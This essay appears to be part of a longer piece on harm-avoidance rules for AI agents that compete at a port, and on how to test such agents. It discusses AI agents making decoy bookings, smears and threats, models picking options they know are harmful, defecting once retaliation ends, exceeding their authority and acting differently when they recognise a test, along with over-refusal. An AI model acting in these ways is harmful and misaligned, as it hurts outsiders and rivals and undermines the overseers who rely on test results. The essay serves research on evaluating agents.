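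A price war can also hurt outsiders. If Birch can only afford to charge $7 by skipping brake checks, other drivers bear the risk. The rule should then require the brake checks without restricting the price. Some agreements between rivals don't hurt outsiders. When Alder and Birch share a dock window, they free a slot for another trucker, and a rule can allow that as long as the two agents don't also discuss what they charge.

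## Deciding which moves the rule covers

When two hauliers agree to stop fighting each other for business, their customers pay more, so a harm-avoidance rule has to specify which moves it covers rather than forbid conflict in general. A rule for competing agents also has to be consistent with the guidance two leading AI developers have published, which would apply to an agent in Alder's position.

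### What AI developers already ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior the company wants its Claude models to have. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party, "but without representing their interests". Alder's agent could therefore press Birch for every dollar of the surplus, but it couldn't invent a better offer from another firm.

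Human negotiators often work under a looser standard. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but under a comment to the rules, claims about what a client would settle for ordinarily don't count. A lawyer for Alder could announce a limit of $50 when the real limit is $70. Anthropic wants Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" anyone it deals with, so Alder's agent could keep its limit secret but couldn't state a false one.

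The constitution also counts financial loss, including losses to third parties, among the harms Claude should weigh. The relevant factors include how likely and severe a harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects, and whether they consented. Birch's $20 loss in the auction is small, falls on one firm, and follows from a bid Birch chose to make. The decoy bookings cost ten shippers a total of $150, and those shippers didn't consent and can't call back the ship. These factors correctly make the decoy bookings worse than the auction loss, but they don't settle whether losing a fair contest is a harm at all.

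Anthropic tells Claude to consider its counterfactual impact, for example whether requested information is freely available anyway. This factor could also mislead a trading agent at a busy port into excusing decoys whenever another firm's software was about to take the slots.

Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody requested. That standard is less useful when agents compete, because each agent usually gets a goal and chooses the method itself, as when Alder asked for the morning slot without mentioning decoys.

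Anthropic's customers face separate limits under its usage policy. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that, from 12 November 2026, the policy bans fake reviews, fake websites and bots that pose as humans, in commercial campaigns as well as political ones. A firm that spread a smear through fake customer reviews would break that policy.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, reorganizes it around five values, one of which is harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Another of the values, care, includes attention to the people affected and to social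 and professional norms. (OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports.)

OpenAI's guidance on side effects comes closest to a rule about outsiders. The company added it for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Under the *Model Spec* (2025), a model should keep each action proportionate to its objective and favor approaches that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. That counts against the decoys. But a winning bid also disrupts a non-user, and the guidance gives no way to tell the two apart.

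In the 2025 version, neither developers nor users could override this principle. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the 2026 version explicitly lets users override it. The change may have little practical effect, because users could already decide much about which side effects to accept. Letting users override the principle is still wrong for a competing agent. Alder can accept a side effect that it will bear itself, such as a higher fuel bill, but it has no standing to accept one on behalf of ten shippers.

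OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the guidance on side effects as a list of considerations to weigh against others, such as finishing the task quickly. An agent that bids for dock slots all day needs a more definite rule.

### Five candidate rules

A good way to compare rules is to apply them to the same moves. Most of these eight moves come from earlier examples and use the same figures.

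- **Winning bid.** Alder outbids Birch at $81. Birch loses the $20 it would have made, and total value rises by $20.
- **Spiteful bid.** Alder pushes the price up until Birch pays $79, then stops. Birch loses $19 to the terminal.
- **Walking away.** Alder holds a dock window and ends talks about sharing it. Birch is where it was before the talks.
- **Decoy bookings.** Alder books ten slots with no trucks to send. Ten small shippers lose $150.
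- **Destructive threat.** Alder's agent threatens to jam Birch's dispatch system unless Birch pays $40. Birch pays.
- **Smear.** Alder's agent invents a story about Birch's brakes. Birch's customers switch to Alder, which hauls just as well at the same price.
- **Price cut.** Alder starts a price war, and the price of hauling a pallet falls from $10 to $7. The two firms lose $180 a week and shippers gain $255.
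- **Price agreement.** Alder and Birch agree to go back to $10. They gain the $180 and shippers lose the $255.

The baseline is that the agent makes no further move.

| Move | No loss to anyone | No real spillover on outsiders | No fall in total value | No wrongful means | No crossing of another's boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning bid | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
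| Spiteful bid | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Walking away | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Decoy bookings | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| Destructive threat | Forbids | Allows | Allows if Birch pays | Forbids | Forbids |
| Smear | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Unclear |
| Price cut | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Price agreement | Forbids | Allows | Forbids | Forbids if explicit | Allows |

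The "no loss to anyone" rule forbids every move except walking away. It even forbids a price cut that leaves shippers $255 better off. Whether it allows walking away depends on the baseline. If sharing the window would save the two firms $40 between them, walking away would leave both firms worse off than a completed deal, so a rule that used the deal as its baseline would forbid it. Birch could then offer Alder $1 of the $40, and Alder's agent would have to accept. The rule against a fall in total value has the same weakness.

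A rule that protects outsiders from real spillovers stops the decoys but nothing else on the list. It allows the threat and the smear because only Birch loses, and it allows the price agreement because that hurts the shippers through a price. The rule is also too strict. If Alder filled the ten afternoon slots with real trucks, the same shippers would miss the same ship, so the rule would forbid ordinary use of any crowded dock.

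The total-value rule covers the price agreement, but it doesn't cover moves that only shift money, however dishonest. It also forbids some honest bids. Birch lost the slot because its bank wouldn't lend it enough, and total value fell by $5. The rule would therefore forbid Alder's bid because of a credit limit that Alder's agent can't see.

The idea of boundaries comes from the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. In a 2022 series of posts called *«Boundaries»*, he argued that theories of how agents interact should give a larger role to whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a nation's border. His formal version measures how much influence gets inside without passing through the boundary. The idea helps with threats because it suggests that when bargaining fails, each side should leave the other's boundary intact, which would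 rule out jamming Birch's dispatch system.

Boundaries are less useful for things that people share. Alder makes its decoy bookings on a public form and intrudes on nobody, and neither does the price agreement. Customers hear the smear in the ordinary way and make up their own minds, and Birch's reputation exists in their heads rather than inside Birch.

The rule against wrongful means gives the most sensible answers, but only because it brings in a list of wrongs from elsewhere.

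### Losses that are not wrongs

John Stuart Mill defended this kind of rule in chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859). Whoever succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive examination, he wrote, benefits from the loss of others. But disappointed competitors have no legal or moral right to avoid that loss, and society should step in only when the winner used "fraud or treachery, and force". His reason was that people are better off overall if others pursue their aims without worrying about this kind of disappointment.

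Joel Feinberg made the underlying distinction more precise in *Harm to Others* (1984). In one sense, a person suffers harm whenever something sets back her interests. In another, she suffers harm only when someone wrongs her by violating her rights. Feinberg thought the criminal law should cover setbacks that are also wrongs. Birch's loss in the auction is a setback but not a wrong, since a leading bidder has no right to the slot. Wrongs can also occur without a setback, and a rule based on measured losses would miss them. For example, if Alder's agent lies about Birch's brakes and Birch's customers don't believe it, the agent has still wronged Birch, even though Birch loses nothing.

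English judges drew a similar line long before Mill. In *Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707), Keeble owned a pond where he lured wild ducks into nets, and Hickeringill fired guns nearby to frighten them off. Chief Justice Holt ruled for Keeble, but said Hickeringill would have been free to attract the same ducks to a pond of his own. Similarly, he said, a new school may draw pupils away from an old one, but its master may not lie in wait with a gun and scare the children on their way to class. Keeble might lose just as many ducks to a better pond as to gunfire, so the size of his loss can't explain why only the gunfire was wrong.

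In *Mogul Steamship v McGregor* (1892), the House of Lords applied the idea to a trade war. A group of shipowners tried to keep the Mogul company out of the tea trade from China by giving rebates to merchants who shipped only with them, sending ships to compete with Mogul's, and cutting freight rates so far that Mogul could sail only at a loss. The Lords ruled against Mogul because the group had used no unlawful means and aimed to protect its own trade. In the lower court, Lord Justice Bowen had said that letting people trade freely but forbidding any act that harms other traders would be a "strange and impossible counsel of perfection".

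But the group was a cartel, and merchants stood to pay more once it had no competitor. Courts at the time might refuse to enforce a cartel's agreement among its members, but that gave Mogul no claim. Legislators had to address the customers' loss through competition law, and they were slow to do so. The European Union exempted such groups, known as liner conferences, from its ban on price-fixing until October 2008. A list of traditional wrongs is therefore a poor guide to price agreements, and it misses unspoken ones entirely.

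English law offers outsiders limited protection. *OBG v Allan* (2007) settled when a firm can sue a rival for harming it through a third party. Under Lord Hoffmann's test, the rival must have used unlawful means against the third party, thereby interfered with that party's freedom to deal with the firm, and intended to cause the firm loss. The means must generally be something the third party could sue over.

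Suppose the terminal's terms forbid bookings without a truck. Alder's decoy bookings would then break its contract with the terminal and prevent the terminal from serving Birch. Because Alder also intends to hurt Birch, Birch would have an arguable claim. The ten shippers probably wouldn't, because Alder could foresee their loss but had no interest in causing it, and under Lord Hoffmann's test foreseeing a loss is different from intending it. Since the law probably doesn't cover this kind of unintended but foreseeable loss, an agent's rule has to.

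### Where the profit comes from

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath holds businesses to a stricter standard than the law does. He argues that firms may try to beat one another, and that the losers have to accept this, because competition makes markets efficient. But he thinks this doesn't justify profiting from *market failures*, the conditions under which competition stops being efficient. Among other things, a firm should compete through price and quality, minimize the costs it puts on others, avoid exploiting its customers' ignorance, and not put up barriers to new competitors.

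An agent can turn this into a test by asking whether the profit would remain without the failure. If the terminal could tell the decoys from real bookings, it would cancel them and Alder would earn nothing. Alder and Birch can charge $10 only because no third haulier undercuts them. But the winning bid of $81 would still earn Alder $19 if everyone were fully informed.

Heath's standard is too strict if taken literally. When Birch's credit limit decides the auction, Alder profits from a market failure, but it would be impractical for an agent to investigate its rivals' loans before every bid. Economists have also known since the 1950s that removing one market failure can make things worse if others remain. A workable version would cover only failures that the agent creates, worsens or deliberately relies on.

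Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* that AI systems should sometimes take actions that benefit people other than the user, even if this leaves the user slightly worse off. It suggests, for example, that models should encourage positive-sum actions, which increase the total gain, over negative-sum ones.

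Forethought tries to keep AI companies from imposing their own values by limiting these drives to uncontroversial ones. One possible test is how all users, if asked, would want models to behave in every situation, including when other people are using them. This test gives only weak grounds for ruling out the decoys. Birch loses the same amount whether Alder wins with decoys or without them, but Alder earns more with them. If the two firms take turns winning, both earn more if decoys are used, so both would want models to use them. The terminal and the shippers would object, but the test counts their preferences only if they use the model too.

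"Positive-sum" therefore has to count everyone who gains or loses. Otherwise the price agreement would also qualify, since it benefits both hauliers. Forethought proposes ranking these drives below honesty, obedience to the law and human control, partly because an AI with strong goals for society might seek power to achieve them. OpenAI is more cautious and says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. A weak preference seems compatible with both positions if the developer publishes it and it only settles close decisions between otherwise acceptable moves.

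### A combined rule

None of the five candidates works alone, but a rule can take the useful part of each.

1. Do not deceive anyone, use force, make a destructive threat, or break an obligation that a third party can check. This protects rivals as well as outsiders.
2. Do not put real costs on outsiders above a set limit. Using a shared facility on the terms open to everyone doesn't count towards the limit, but holding a place without using it does.
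3. Do not agree with rivals on prices, output or who serves which customers, and do not keep a price high to win a rival's cooperation. Do not sell at a loss to drive a rival out and raise prices later.
4. Otherwise, compete. Outbid, undercut and refuse offers, even though the rival will lose by it.
5. If several permitted moves serve the principal about equally well, choose the one with the best total for everybody.

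The rule permits the winning bid, walking away and the price cut. It forbids the decoys, the threat, the smear and the price agreement. It usually also forbids the spiteful bid, because Alder would earn $19 by winning and nothing by running up the price. If Alder's agent couldn't afford to win but bid anyway to make Birch pay more, the bid would transfer money from Birch to the terminal, and the rule would allow it unless it was part of a plan to drive Birch out.

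The first clause has no minimum size. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules, but Anthropic thinks that clear rules make most sense when errors are very costly, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. An agent that bargains against a determined rival may well meet the last two conditions. If it will lie when enough money is at stake, the rival has no reason to believe anything it says. (The clause is less rigid than it looks. Cancelling a booking under the terminal's published terms breaks no obligation.)

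The second clause needs limits, because almost any action harms some outsider at least a little. The limits below are only examples for a port where a missed slot costs about $15. A hospital's purchasing agent would need different ones.

| Expected real cost to outsiders in one day | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Under $10, and easy to reverse | Goes ahead and records the estimate |
| $10 to $500 | Asks its principal first |
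| Over $500, an unusual risk of injury, or a loss that could ruin someone | Refuses, even if the principal approves |

Suppose Alder's agent holds three slots for an hour while it waits to hear which truck will be ready. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone else wants each slot in that hour, the expected cost is 3 × 0.10 × $15 = $4.50, and the agent can go ahead. Holding ten slots overnight, with an even chance that someone wants each one, has an expected cost of $75, so the agent should ask. The limit has to apply to the day's total. Otherwise, the agent could make a hundred one-hour holds at $1.50 each and cost outsiders $150 without having to ask.

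### Asking the principal

Asking Alder can be useful even though it gains from the holds and will probably approve them. Its dispatcher may know that seven of the ten trucks are in the repair shop, in which case the agent can release their slots. Alder can also get the terminal's permission or pay the shippers for the delay. Its approval puts a person on record as responsible, but it can't raise the upper limit, because others bear the losses.

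The agent shouldn't ask about everything. OpenAI warns in its 2025 Model Spec that constant requests for confirmation can teach users to approve them automatically. A question is worth asking if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer will change the decision, *L* is the loss that this would avoid, and *c* is the cost of waiting. If there is one chance in five that Alder would release the ten overnight slots, asking saves an expected $15, which is probably more than a short delay costs. For the three one-hour holds, asking would save only 90 cents. If no answer arrives in time, the agent should release the slots, since it can try to book them again.

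OpenAI's 2025 version suggests where to keep such limits. Before a long task, the user and the model agree on a scope, which a developer can store as a record listing, for example, the permitted tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost. The developer could add a limit on harm to outsiders and prevent the principal from raising it above the developer's own ceiling.

### Rivals have rights too

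The second candidate in the table counts only harm to outsiders, so it would let an agent do almost anything to a rival. It would even have permitted the attack on the matplotlib maintainer. The first clause of the combined rule therefore applies to everyone, including rivals. Birch has a right to honest dealing, its property and whatever Alder has promised it, but not to the slot or its present customers.

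Exploiting a rival's mistake is harder to classify. Agents will have many chances to do it, since some language-model sellers agree to trades at a loss. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller quoted a price for hare skins by the pound when he meant by the piece, which made them about two thirds cheaper than he intended. The court refused to let the buyer enforce the contract because he must have realized that the price was a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs on a cryptocurrency exchange traded at about 250 times the market rate after a fault. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. It found that he hadn't known of any mistake and that the exchange had been wrong to cancel the trades.

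A language-model agent can notice an obvious mistake while it is trading, so it is more like the buyer of the hare skins than the program in *Quoine*. If Birch's agent offers $800 for a slot that normally sells for $80, Alder's agent should ask whether the price is right before it accepts. By asking, it treats Birch honestly without representing Birch's interests.

The rule still lets a strong agent take more of the surplus from a weak one, as the Opus sellers did in Anthropic's office market, where the losses were small. If such losses accumulate among people who can't afford good agents, that will be a serious problem, but a seller's agent can't solve it by bargaining badly for its own principal. Anthropic does list the vulnerability of the people involved among the factors Claude should weigh, which is a good reason to be gentler with a confused individual than with a shipping company.

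### Hiding behind outsiders

If Alder's agent must never hurt outsiders, Birch can protect itself by making sure that Alder's response would hurt some. Suppose Birch makes its decoy bookings from an account that two small shippers also use for real trucks. Asking the terminal to suspend the account would stop the decoys, but the two shippers would lose their slots. An absolute rule would forbid that request, which would leave Alder unable to stop the decoys and encourage Birch to use the same tactic again.

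The combined rule sets a limit instead of an absolute ban. Suspending the account costs two shippers $30, but leaving the decoys in place costs ten others $150. Since $30 is above the lower limit, the agent should take the choice to Alder, which can ask the terminal to decide. There is often a better option, and here the terminal could ask for a truck's registration number with every booking and cancel only those without one, which would cost the two shippers nothing.

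Alder's agent should give the shippers' losses full weight even though Birch put them in the way, because the shippers didn't choose to be there. The law of war treats human shields similarly. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an army that hides behind civilians breaks the law, but its enemy still has to take precautions to protect them.

Birch could respond by adding more real shippers to the account, until suspending it would do more harm than the decoys. If the terminal can't separate the bookings, the rule will then protect a cheat, and Alder will have to rely on a complaint or a claim for compensation. But Birch has to attract real customers to keep up this defense, and they have good reason to leave once they learn what Birch is doing.

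### Losing business

Alder makes $30 with decoys and $19 with an honest bid, so the rule costs it $11 in that auction. If firms choose whichever agent earns them most, they will drop an agent that follows the rule. The simulated users that Willis and colleagues studied similarly drifted towards selfish strategies.

A small change to the market often removes the disadvantage. Without no-show charges, the decoys would earn Alder $40, which is $21 more than the honest bid. That is $2.10 for each of the ten decoys, so a no-show fee above $2.10 makes honest bidding more profitable. APM Terminals charges $65. Such a fee won't stop everyone, because some slots are worth far more than the $100 in this example, but with it the restrained agent needn't lose most contests.

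Restraint may also bring in business. Anthropic argues that Claude is in an unusually repeated game, because it deals with so many people that one dishonest act can damage trust in it everywhere. A terminal that catches one agent making decoy bookings may refuse every agent built on the same model, including agents used by firms that did nothing wrong. Evidence from Andon Labs' vending-machine simulations is mixed. Fable 5 and Opus 5 both misbehaved, but Fable 5 came last and Opus 5 came first.

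When nobody notices a harm or makes the principal pay for it, an agent's restraint will leave its principal worse off, and the developer should tell its customers so. Forethought wants AI companies to uphold prosocial norms even under competitive pressure to make their models follow instructions as closely as possible. That is hard for a company whose rivals don't uphold them. A legal duty on all AI companies would be more reliable, at least for the clauses that courts can already enforce, such as the bans on fraud and price-fixing.

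### Effects the agent can't see

Alder's agent doesn't know who the ten shippers are, let alone how a missed ship affects their customers. If the rule required it to trace every consequence, it would either fail to act or invent figures. OpenAI's new wording helps by limiting the duty to foreseeable consequences, but a model that can reason at length can foresee many consequences, most of which won't happen.

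The combined rule therefore relies mostly on facts the agent already knows, such as whether it has a truck for each booking, whether a statement is true, and whether it has discussed prices with Birch. It needs an estimate only for the second clause, and even a rough one will usually distinguish a $5 problem from a $500 one.

Small effects that add up are a bigger difficulty. If fifty hauliers use the same agent and each costs outsiders $9 a day, the total is $450 a day, but no agent reaches the $10 at which it would have to ask. Only somebody who can see across all fifty can correct this. Anthropic notes that it can see patterns across many interactions that a single conversation doesn't reveal, and gives this as a reason for providing Claude with more specific guidelines.

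Forethought suggests a similar division of labor for prosocial drives, in which humans and separate AI systems work out which drives would do the most good and train them into the deployed models, so those models don't have to reason about the future of society themselves. At a port, the developer or the terminal would watch how long trucks wait and how many booked slots stay empty. If both rose after the fifty hauliers adopted the agent, the developer could cut each agent's daily limit from $10 to $2.

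## Testing an agent against the rule

Cutting the daily limit from $10 to $2 helps only if the agent obeys limits. An agent can explain the combined rule correctly and still break it to make money, so the developer has to test how it behaves. The test must also check that the agent bids to win when only a rival could lose, because otherwise an agent could pass by never bidding.

### The paired test

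A *paired test* uses two scenarios in which the agent can make the same aggressive move for the same gain, but the move harms an outsider in only one of them.

Suppose again that Alder's agent can win the morning slot at $81, a gain of $19 for Alder and a loss of $20 for Birch. To arrive on time, Alder's truck has to wait an hour on a side road. In the harmful version, that road is the only way out of a yard where ten small shippers park their trucks, so they miss the ship and lose $15 each. In the clean version, the yard is empty.

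In both versions the agent can open the port's list of trucks in the yard, but its instructions don't mention the shippers, and Alder doesn't answer messages. Under the combined rule, an agent that expects to cost outsiders $150 has to ask its principal first, so without an answer it should let the slot go, but in the clean version it should bid.

If the harmful version also had a higher bid or a ruder message, nobody could tell whether the agent had reacted to the harm to the shippers or to the aggression. Another set of pairs can check for this by keeping the yard empty and varying only how aggressive a move the agent has to make. An agent that follows the rule should be as willing to jump straight to $81 as to raise its bid gradually from $61.

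The agent can fail in two ways. Its *harmful-move rate* is the share of harmful versions in which it makes the move. Its *over-refusal rate* is the share of clean versions in which it declines a move that would not have hurt any outsider.

In a hypothetical test of 100 pairs, a cautious agent takes 8 of the 100 harmful moves and declines 30 of the 100 clean bids. The table compares it with three other hypothetical agents.

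| Agent | Harmful moves taken | Clean bids declined | Right answers | Outsiders' loss | Alder's lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 | 30 | 81% | $1,200 | $570 |
| Reckless | 30 | 8 | 81% | $4,500 | $152 |
| Never bids | 0 | 100 | 50% | $0 | $1,900 |
| Always bids | 100 | 0 | 50% | $15,000 | $0 |

The cautious and reckless agents have the same score, but the reckless one does almost four times as much harm to outsiders. A test that counted only harmful moves would be even worse, because it would rank the agent that never bids above all the others.

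A report should also give the two rates separately because harmful and clean moves aren't equally common in real work. Suppose only one bid in 20 would block an occupied yard. In 1,000 bids, the cautious agent would then block a yard 4 times, costing shippers $600, and decline 285 clean bids, costing Alder $5,415. Alder would probably replace it. The reckless agent would cost less in total, $2,250 for shippers and $1,444 for Alder, but most of the loss would fall on people who never chose the agent.

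The share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right is also useful. For the cautious agent, this share must be between 62 and 70 percent, depending on how often its two kinds of error occur in the same pair. An agent that always ignores the yard list and treats both versions alike gets no pair right, even though half of its answers are correct.

In *ManagerBench*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on models from 2024 and 2025. They gave each model management decisions in which one option met a business goal but hurt people, while the other was safe but missed the goal. In a control set, the option that met the goal damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

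GPT-4o avoided harming people in 44 percent of cases and pursued the goal in 97 percent of the control cases. For GPT-5 with little reasoning, the figures were 89 and 42 percent. Their combined scores were 61 and 57, so a buyer who saw only those scores would think the two models behaved similarly. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harming people in 96 percent of cases but gave up the goal to protect objects in most of the control cases.

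When Simhi and colleagues asked models directly how harmful the options were, the answers matched human judgments, but the models still chose harmful options. An agent's explanation of a rule should therefore not be accepted as evidence that it will follow the rule. However, the two sets in *ManagerBench* contain different stories, so they are not matched pairs. The model also reads about the harm and picks one of two written options, whereas an agent at a port would have to discover the shippers itself.

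### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent takes no harmful moves in 300 independent trials. If its true harmful-move rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>

The chance of a perfect record in 300 trials falls to 5 percent when the true violation rate, *p*, is about 0.01. At 95 percent confidence, a perfect record therefore still allows a true rate of about 1 percent. With 1,000 chances a year to block an occupied yard, an agent with that rate would do so about ten times.

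Dividing 3 by the number of trials is a quick way to get the same answer, so ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a violation. The cautious agent's 8 violations in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 15 percent.

The calculation assumes that each trial gives new information. Three hundred runs of the yard scenario show how reliably the agent handles that yard, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle a blocked gate or a hoarded booking. A developer should run most of the trials on different scenarios and use repeats mainly to measure how much the agent's choice varies by chance.

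### GT-HarmBench and the people outside the game

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios in which two parties each choose between two actions. The scenarios are based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 risks that involved strategic interaction, matched each to the games that could describe it, and wrote 1,816 stories. It also graded the stories for realism and fit with the game, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both. Having one model write and grade the stories is a weakness, but two people who classified a sample of 30 gave the same label to 26.

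The stories use six standard games. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In *Chicken*, each wants the other to give way, and the result is disastrous if neither does. In the *Stag Hunt*, each does best by joining a shared effort, but only if the other joins too. In the *Battle of the Sexes*, both want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. In *Coordination*, they want to make the same choice and don't mind which. *No Conflict* is a check in which one choice is plainly best for both.

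| Game | Scenarios | Socially best outcome reached |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% |

Each model chose for both players, without communication between them. Overall, the models reached the socially best outcome 61 percent of the time, ranging from 33 percent for Qwen3 30B to 87 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In repeat runs on some scenarios, models made their usual choice 92 percent of the time, so more runs of the same scenarios would have added little information.

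Cobben and colleagues then added descriptions of five arrangements that might help, and tested them on six models. The best was a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player, which raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points. Binding contracts raised it by only 3. In Chicken, contracts and messages between the players made things worse. Once a model had read that the other side would give way, it often pressed ahead, and the share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6 percent to 38 percent with contracts and 26 percent with messages. (All of these arrangements existed only as text in the prompt. A mediator at a real port would also have to know what to recommend.)

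For their main results, Cobben and colleagues define the "socially best" outcome as the one with the highest total payoff for the two players, counting nobody else. Their two other measures, one based on the worse-off player and one that balances total gain against equality, use the same two payoffs. In one scenario, two defense ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or build them faster. Civilians whom a misfiring drone might kill affect the score only to the extent that the scenario makes their deaths bad for the ministers.

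A price agreement between Alder and Birch would score very well on this measure, because it raises their joint profit and the measure leaves out the shippers' loss. The benchmark is good evidence about whether agents waste gains they could share, but a developer can't use its score as a harmful-move rate.

### Cooperation across 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation across providers and generations* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining, trust games and Chicken. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the opponents were other models or simple programs with fixed strategies.

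All 25 models were similarly competitive in auctions, scoring between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index that covered several auction types. But in games where players can cooperate by giving up some of their own payoff, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5 percent (Claude Opus 4.6). A developer who tested agents only in auctions would miss nearly all of this difference.

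Cooperation also changed between model versions. It rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini. Defection therefore nearly doubled between the two OpenAI models, from about 50 to 94 percent. Affonso's warning that a firm making that switch would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently" is wrong, but the increase is still large enough that a firm should repeat its tests after every update.

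The timing of a test also matters. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. A test that ended before the tenth round would have missed this change. Some of the pairs for Alder's agent should therefore fall on the last day before Birch leaves the port.

Affonso ran only one trial of each combination with the most advanced models, and didn't test at scale whether a realistic cover story changes the results. The study also doesn't measure losses to people outside a game. In the game called *third-party punishment*, the third party is a player who can pay to punish another, not a bystander who bears a loss. The games therefore can't show whether a model that cooperates 71.5 percent of the time would avoid harming outsiders or would collude with rivals at outsiders' expense.

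### Authority to accept a deal

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests whether agents keep their duties to their own principals. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios about everyday matters such as refunds, rental deposits and medical bills. A simulated principal sets a limit and tells the agent which offers it may accept alone and which it has to ask about. In some scenarios the principal tightens the limit halfway through. A fixed program plays the other side, so every agent faces the same opponent.

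To succeed, an agent must reach the right outcome without accepting a deal below the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential facts. The 17 models Liu tested, all of which anyone can download and run, succeeded in 6 to 75 percent of scenarios, compared with 92 percent for a simple hand-written program. Of the agreements the models reached, 48 percent involved at least one breach. Agents exceeded their authority in 2 to 23 percent of scenarios, either by accepting an offer they should have asked about or by sharing a protected document.

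None of this shows whether an agent escalates only when its principal has authorized it. In Liu's test, escalating means taking a complaint to a higher level when an institution refuses to change its position, and the test counts this as diligence. In one exchange, an agent seeking a credit from an internet provider threatened a formal complaint unless its client got at least $145. Liu counts the message as a failure because it revealed the client's limit. Whether the client had grounds for a complaint doesn't affect the score.

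A developer could fill this gap by permitting the agent to complain to a manager but not to threaten a lawsuit, and then counting how often it threatens one. Measuring harm to outsiders would require a separate addition, because the scoring covers only what happens to the principal. An agent that won a refund by jamming a helpline that other customers needed would lose no points.

The design is still worth copying. Liu runs each dispute with seven different tactics from the other side and checks that the agent's initial prompt is character-for-character identical each time. Likewise, only the list of parked trucks should differ between runs of the yard test.

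Liu also added code that blocks unauthorized deals. On the one model tested, the code stopped nearly all of them but didn't prevent leaked secrets, because it didn't check the agent's messages. Software can stop Alder's agent from holding more than three slots at a time, but it can't stop the agent from lying about Birch's brakes unless it also checks what the agent writes.

### How tests mislead

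A prompt that names the victim makes an agent look more careful than it is, because the agent can easily guess from a line like "Ten small shippers will miss their ship" what is being tested. *HarvestBench* (2026) does not mention the possible harm in its task instructions, but agents can use extra fuel to avoid driving over animals. All the models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, so results for one kind of victim may not hold for another.

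The agent's record of lookups shows whether its low harmful-move rate depends on a hint in the prompt. It does if the agent opens the yard list in nearly every run whose prompt mentions shippers but in few of the others. An agent that never opens the list and happens to decline has not followed the rule either.

A model may also recognize a test and behave better, or decide that nobody real can get hurt and behave worse, as some models apparently did in the vending-machine simulation. Cobben and colleagues had another model search 2,666 records of reasoning for signs that a model had recognized the test and changed its behavior. That model flagged only 9 (0.34 percent). This is reassuring but not conclusive, because they had only summaries of the reasoning for half of the ten models, and a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

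The logs can still help when the agent's reasoning doesn't mention a test. A developer can take requests from the agent's real work, with their original formatting, odd prices and irrelevant messages, replay them in the test environment, and compare the results with those from the invented scenarios. If the agent blocks yards much more often in the replays, it was probably treating the invented scenarios as tests.

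The wording of a scenario can change an agent's choice even when the stakes stay the same. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories, the share of socially best choices fell by 10.6 points. Changing the order of the options in the Coordination game lowered success by 10.5 points. Simhi and colleagues found that a sentence stressing the goal's importance cut some models' harm avoidance by more than ten points.

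To detect such effects, the developer has to log the exact prompt, including the order of the options, and run each pair with several wordings. If an agent blocks the yard when the prompt gives profits in a table but not when it describes them in a sentence, the agent is responding to the format. The developer may also find clues in the agent's reasoning. Cobben and colleagues analyzed the reasoning of four models and found that talk of maximizing payoffs was more common before bad outcomes, while talk of everyone's welfare was more common before good ones.

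The last common problem is a judge that penalizes tone instead of effect. Developers often use a language model to grade transcripts, and it may flag "Take it or leave it, we're done at $81" but pass a courteous message from an agent whose truck is blocking ten others.

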